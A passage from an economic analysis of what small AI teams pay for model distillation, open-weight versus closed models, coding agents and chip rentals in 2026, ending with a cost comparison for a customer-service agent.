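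A small developer who distills a larger model spends more on the text it generates than on training. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at $15 per million output tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs less than $400 at the H800 rental price. A narrow task might need only 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, which would cost $1,500 to generate. The price and terms of the larger model therefore matter far more than the price of chips.

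Large developers object when competitors train on their models' outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Google has complained too. According to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it reasons. Both accusers have a commercial interest in stopping the practice. A small team that collects 100,000 examples for a customer-service agent sends about as many prompts as the actor Google complained about, so a provider that blocks copying by counting prompts might block the team as well.

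### If the large developer changes its terms

A team that loses access to a closed model's outputs can train on those of an open-weight model instead, if the licence allows it. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so the team would lose some quality but could still build most narrow tools.

A small team would be worse off if developers stopped publishing weights. It could keep using the models it had, but they would fall further behind the leading ones. If the time horizons of leading agents doubled every four months, a team stuck with old weights would fall behind by a factor of eight in a year. In the earlier example of a stall with fast-growing budgets, where doubling took 5.1 months, the factor would be about five. Alibaba and Meta have moved towards closed models, but Epoch AI notes that Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the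 weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success.

Good open-weight models also limit what closed developers can charge, because a customer whose API doubles in price can switch to another provider or host an open-weight model itself. Without these models, small teams would depend on competition between a handful of companies to keep prices down, and all of those companies would face higher costs in a stall.

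### Coding agents in place of extra staff

A coding agent costs little compared with a programmer. *ServerBench* (2026) had 11 agents build specialised software for running two small models, a job for which a team hosting its own model might hire an expert. At October 2026 prices, an agent's work on one of the small models cost from $1.64 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $127 with Kimi K3. An engineer paid $100 an hour would earn $127 in about 75 minutes.

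A finished product can still be expensive to build when its code is cheap to generate. Claude Sonnet 5 passed all 50 of the code-writing tests set by Kasnesis and colleagues, which checked that the code compiled and contained the required functions. But when people asked the real system for automations that needed planning or code, only 15 of 20 worked. Some failures came from bugs in the surrounding software. One function always returned an empty record, so an agent meant to count events kept reporting zero even though its own code was correct.

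In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A small team can still gain a lot from such agents if somebody checks the results. Suppose, for illustration, that programming is 40% of the work on a product and an agent makes it five times as fast. The whole job then takes only 32% less time, because the agent doesn't speed up testing, customer support or decisions about what to build. A large increase in code may therefore bring only a modest increase in products.

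### Getting chips in 2026

Teams that needed their own chips had a harder time in 2026 than those that used an API. Startups could once rent a cluster without a long commitment, but by autumn cloud companies were asking for multi-year contracts, often with up to 30% paid upfront and sometimes with a guarantor, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper had reported in the spring that CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

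In 2025, a company backed by the startup accelerator Y Combinator needed 120 chips for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $3 an hour per chip, roughly the price of an H100 in August 2026, the run would cost about $530,000. A three-year contract for the same chips would cost $9.5 million, and 30% of that is $2.8 million, more than five times the cost of the run. Y Combinator responded by opening a cluster for its own startups in July. Some venture capital firms also reserve chips and rent them to companies they invest in, so whether a startup gets any can depend on its choice of investor.

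A signed contract did not guarantee access to computing power. The open-model developer Arcee lost a deal for money and computing power when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule. Other startups accepted providers with weak security because they could find nobody better. Some startups had rented chips for customers who never came. They resold that capacity, which may have helped teams that needed chips for only a few weeks.

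### A customer-service agent, two ways

Suppose a team wants an agent to answer customers' questions, and each conversation takes ten model calls. If each call has 8,000 input and 200 output tokens, the size given in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, a conversation uses 80,000 input and 2,000 output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a conversation costs $0.27. The spending reported by Kasnesis and colleagues implies about the same input price for Sonnet 5. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cost them a quarter as much for the same work, so this example uses $0.07 per conversation for a small model.

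The alternative is a fine-tuned open model with 8 billion parameters on one H100. Renting the chip at $3 an hour costs $2,190 a month. The example includes another $1,500 a month for staff time to maintain the system, but leaves out the cost of fine-tuning, which is about $80. In the last column, the chip's rent is 60% higher. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen by that much in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times.

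| Conversations per month | Large model, API | Small model, API | Own model, normal rent | Own model, rent up 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $1,350 | $340 | $3,690 | $5,000 |
| 20,000 | $5,400 | $1,350 | $3,690 | $5,000 |
| 100,000 | $27,000 | $6,750 | $3,690 | $5,000 |

One chip is enough in every row, though at 100,000 conversations it has to serve several customers at once. Hosting becomes cheaper than the large model at about 13,700 conversations a month at the normal rent, and at about 18,500 at the higher rent. For a team with 20,000 conversations a month, the higher rent reduces the monthly saving from $1,710 to about $400.

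Repeated input and failure rates can also change which option is cheaper. If three-quarters of the input is the same every time and the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for that part, a conversation with the large model costs $0.11 instead of $0.27. The API then costs $2,160 for 20,000 conversations, which is cheaper than hosting at either rent. If the fine-tuned model fails in one more conversation out of 50 than the large model, and each failure takes $5 worth of an employee's time, the failures cost $2,000 a month, more than the team saved by hosting at the normal rent.

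A stall would cost the team that hosts its model about as much as the rent increase does. After three years of a stall, the team would still pay $3,690 a month, including staff. If price-performance instead improved 1.4-fold a year, the same computing power would rent for about $1.09 an hour by then, and the team would pay $2,300 a month, about $1,400 less. The rent increase adds $1,310 a month, but it happened within a single year and could reverse as quickly.
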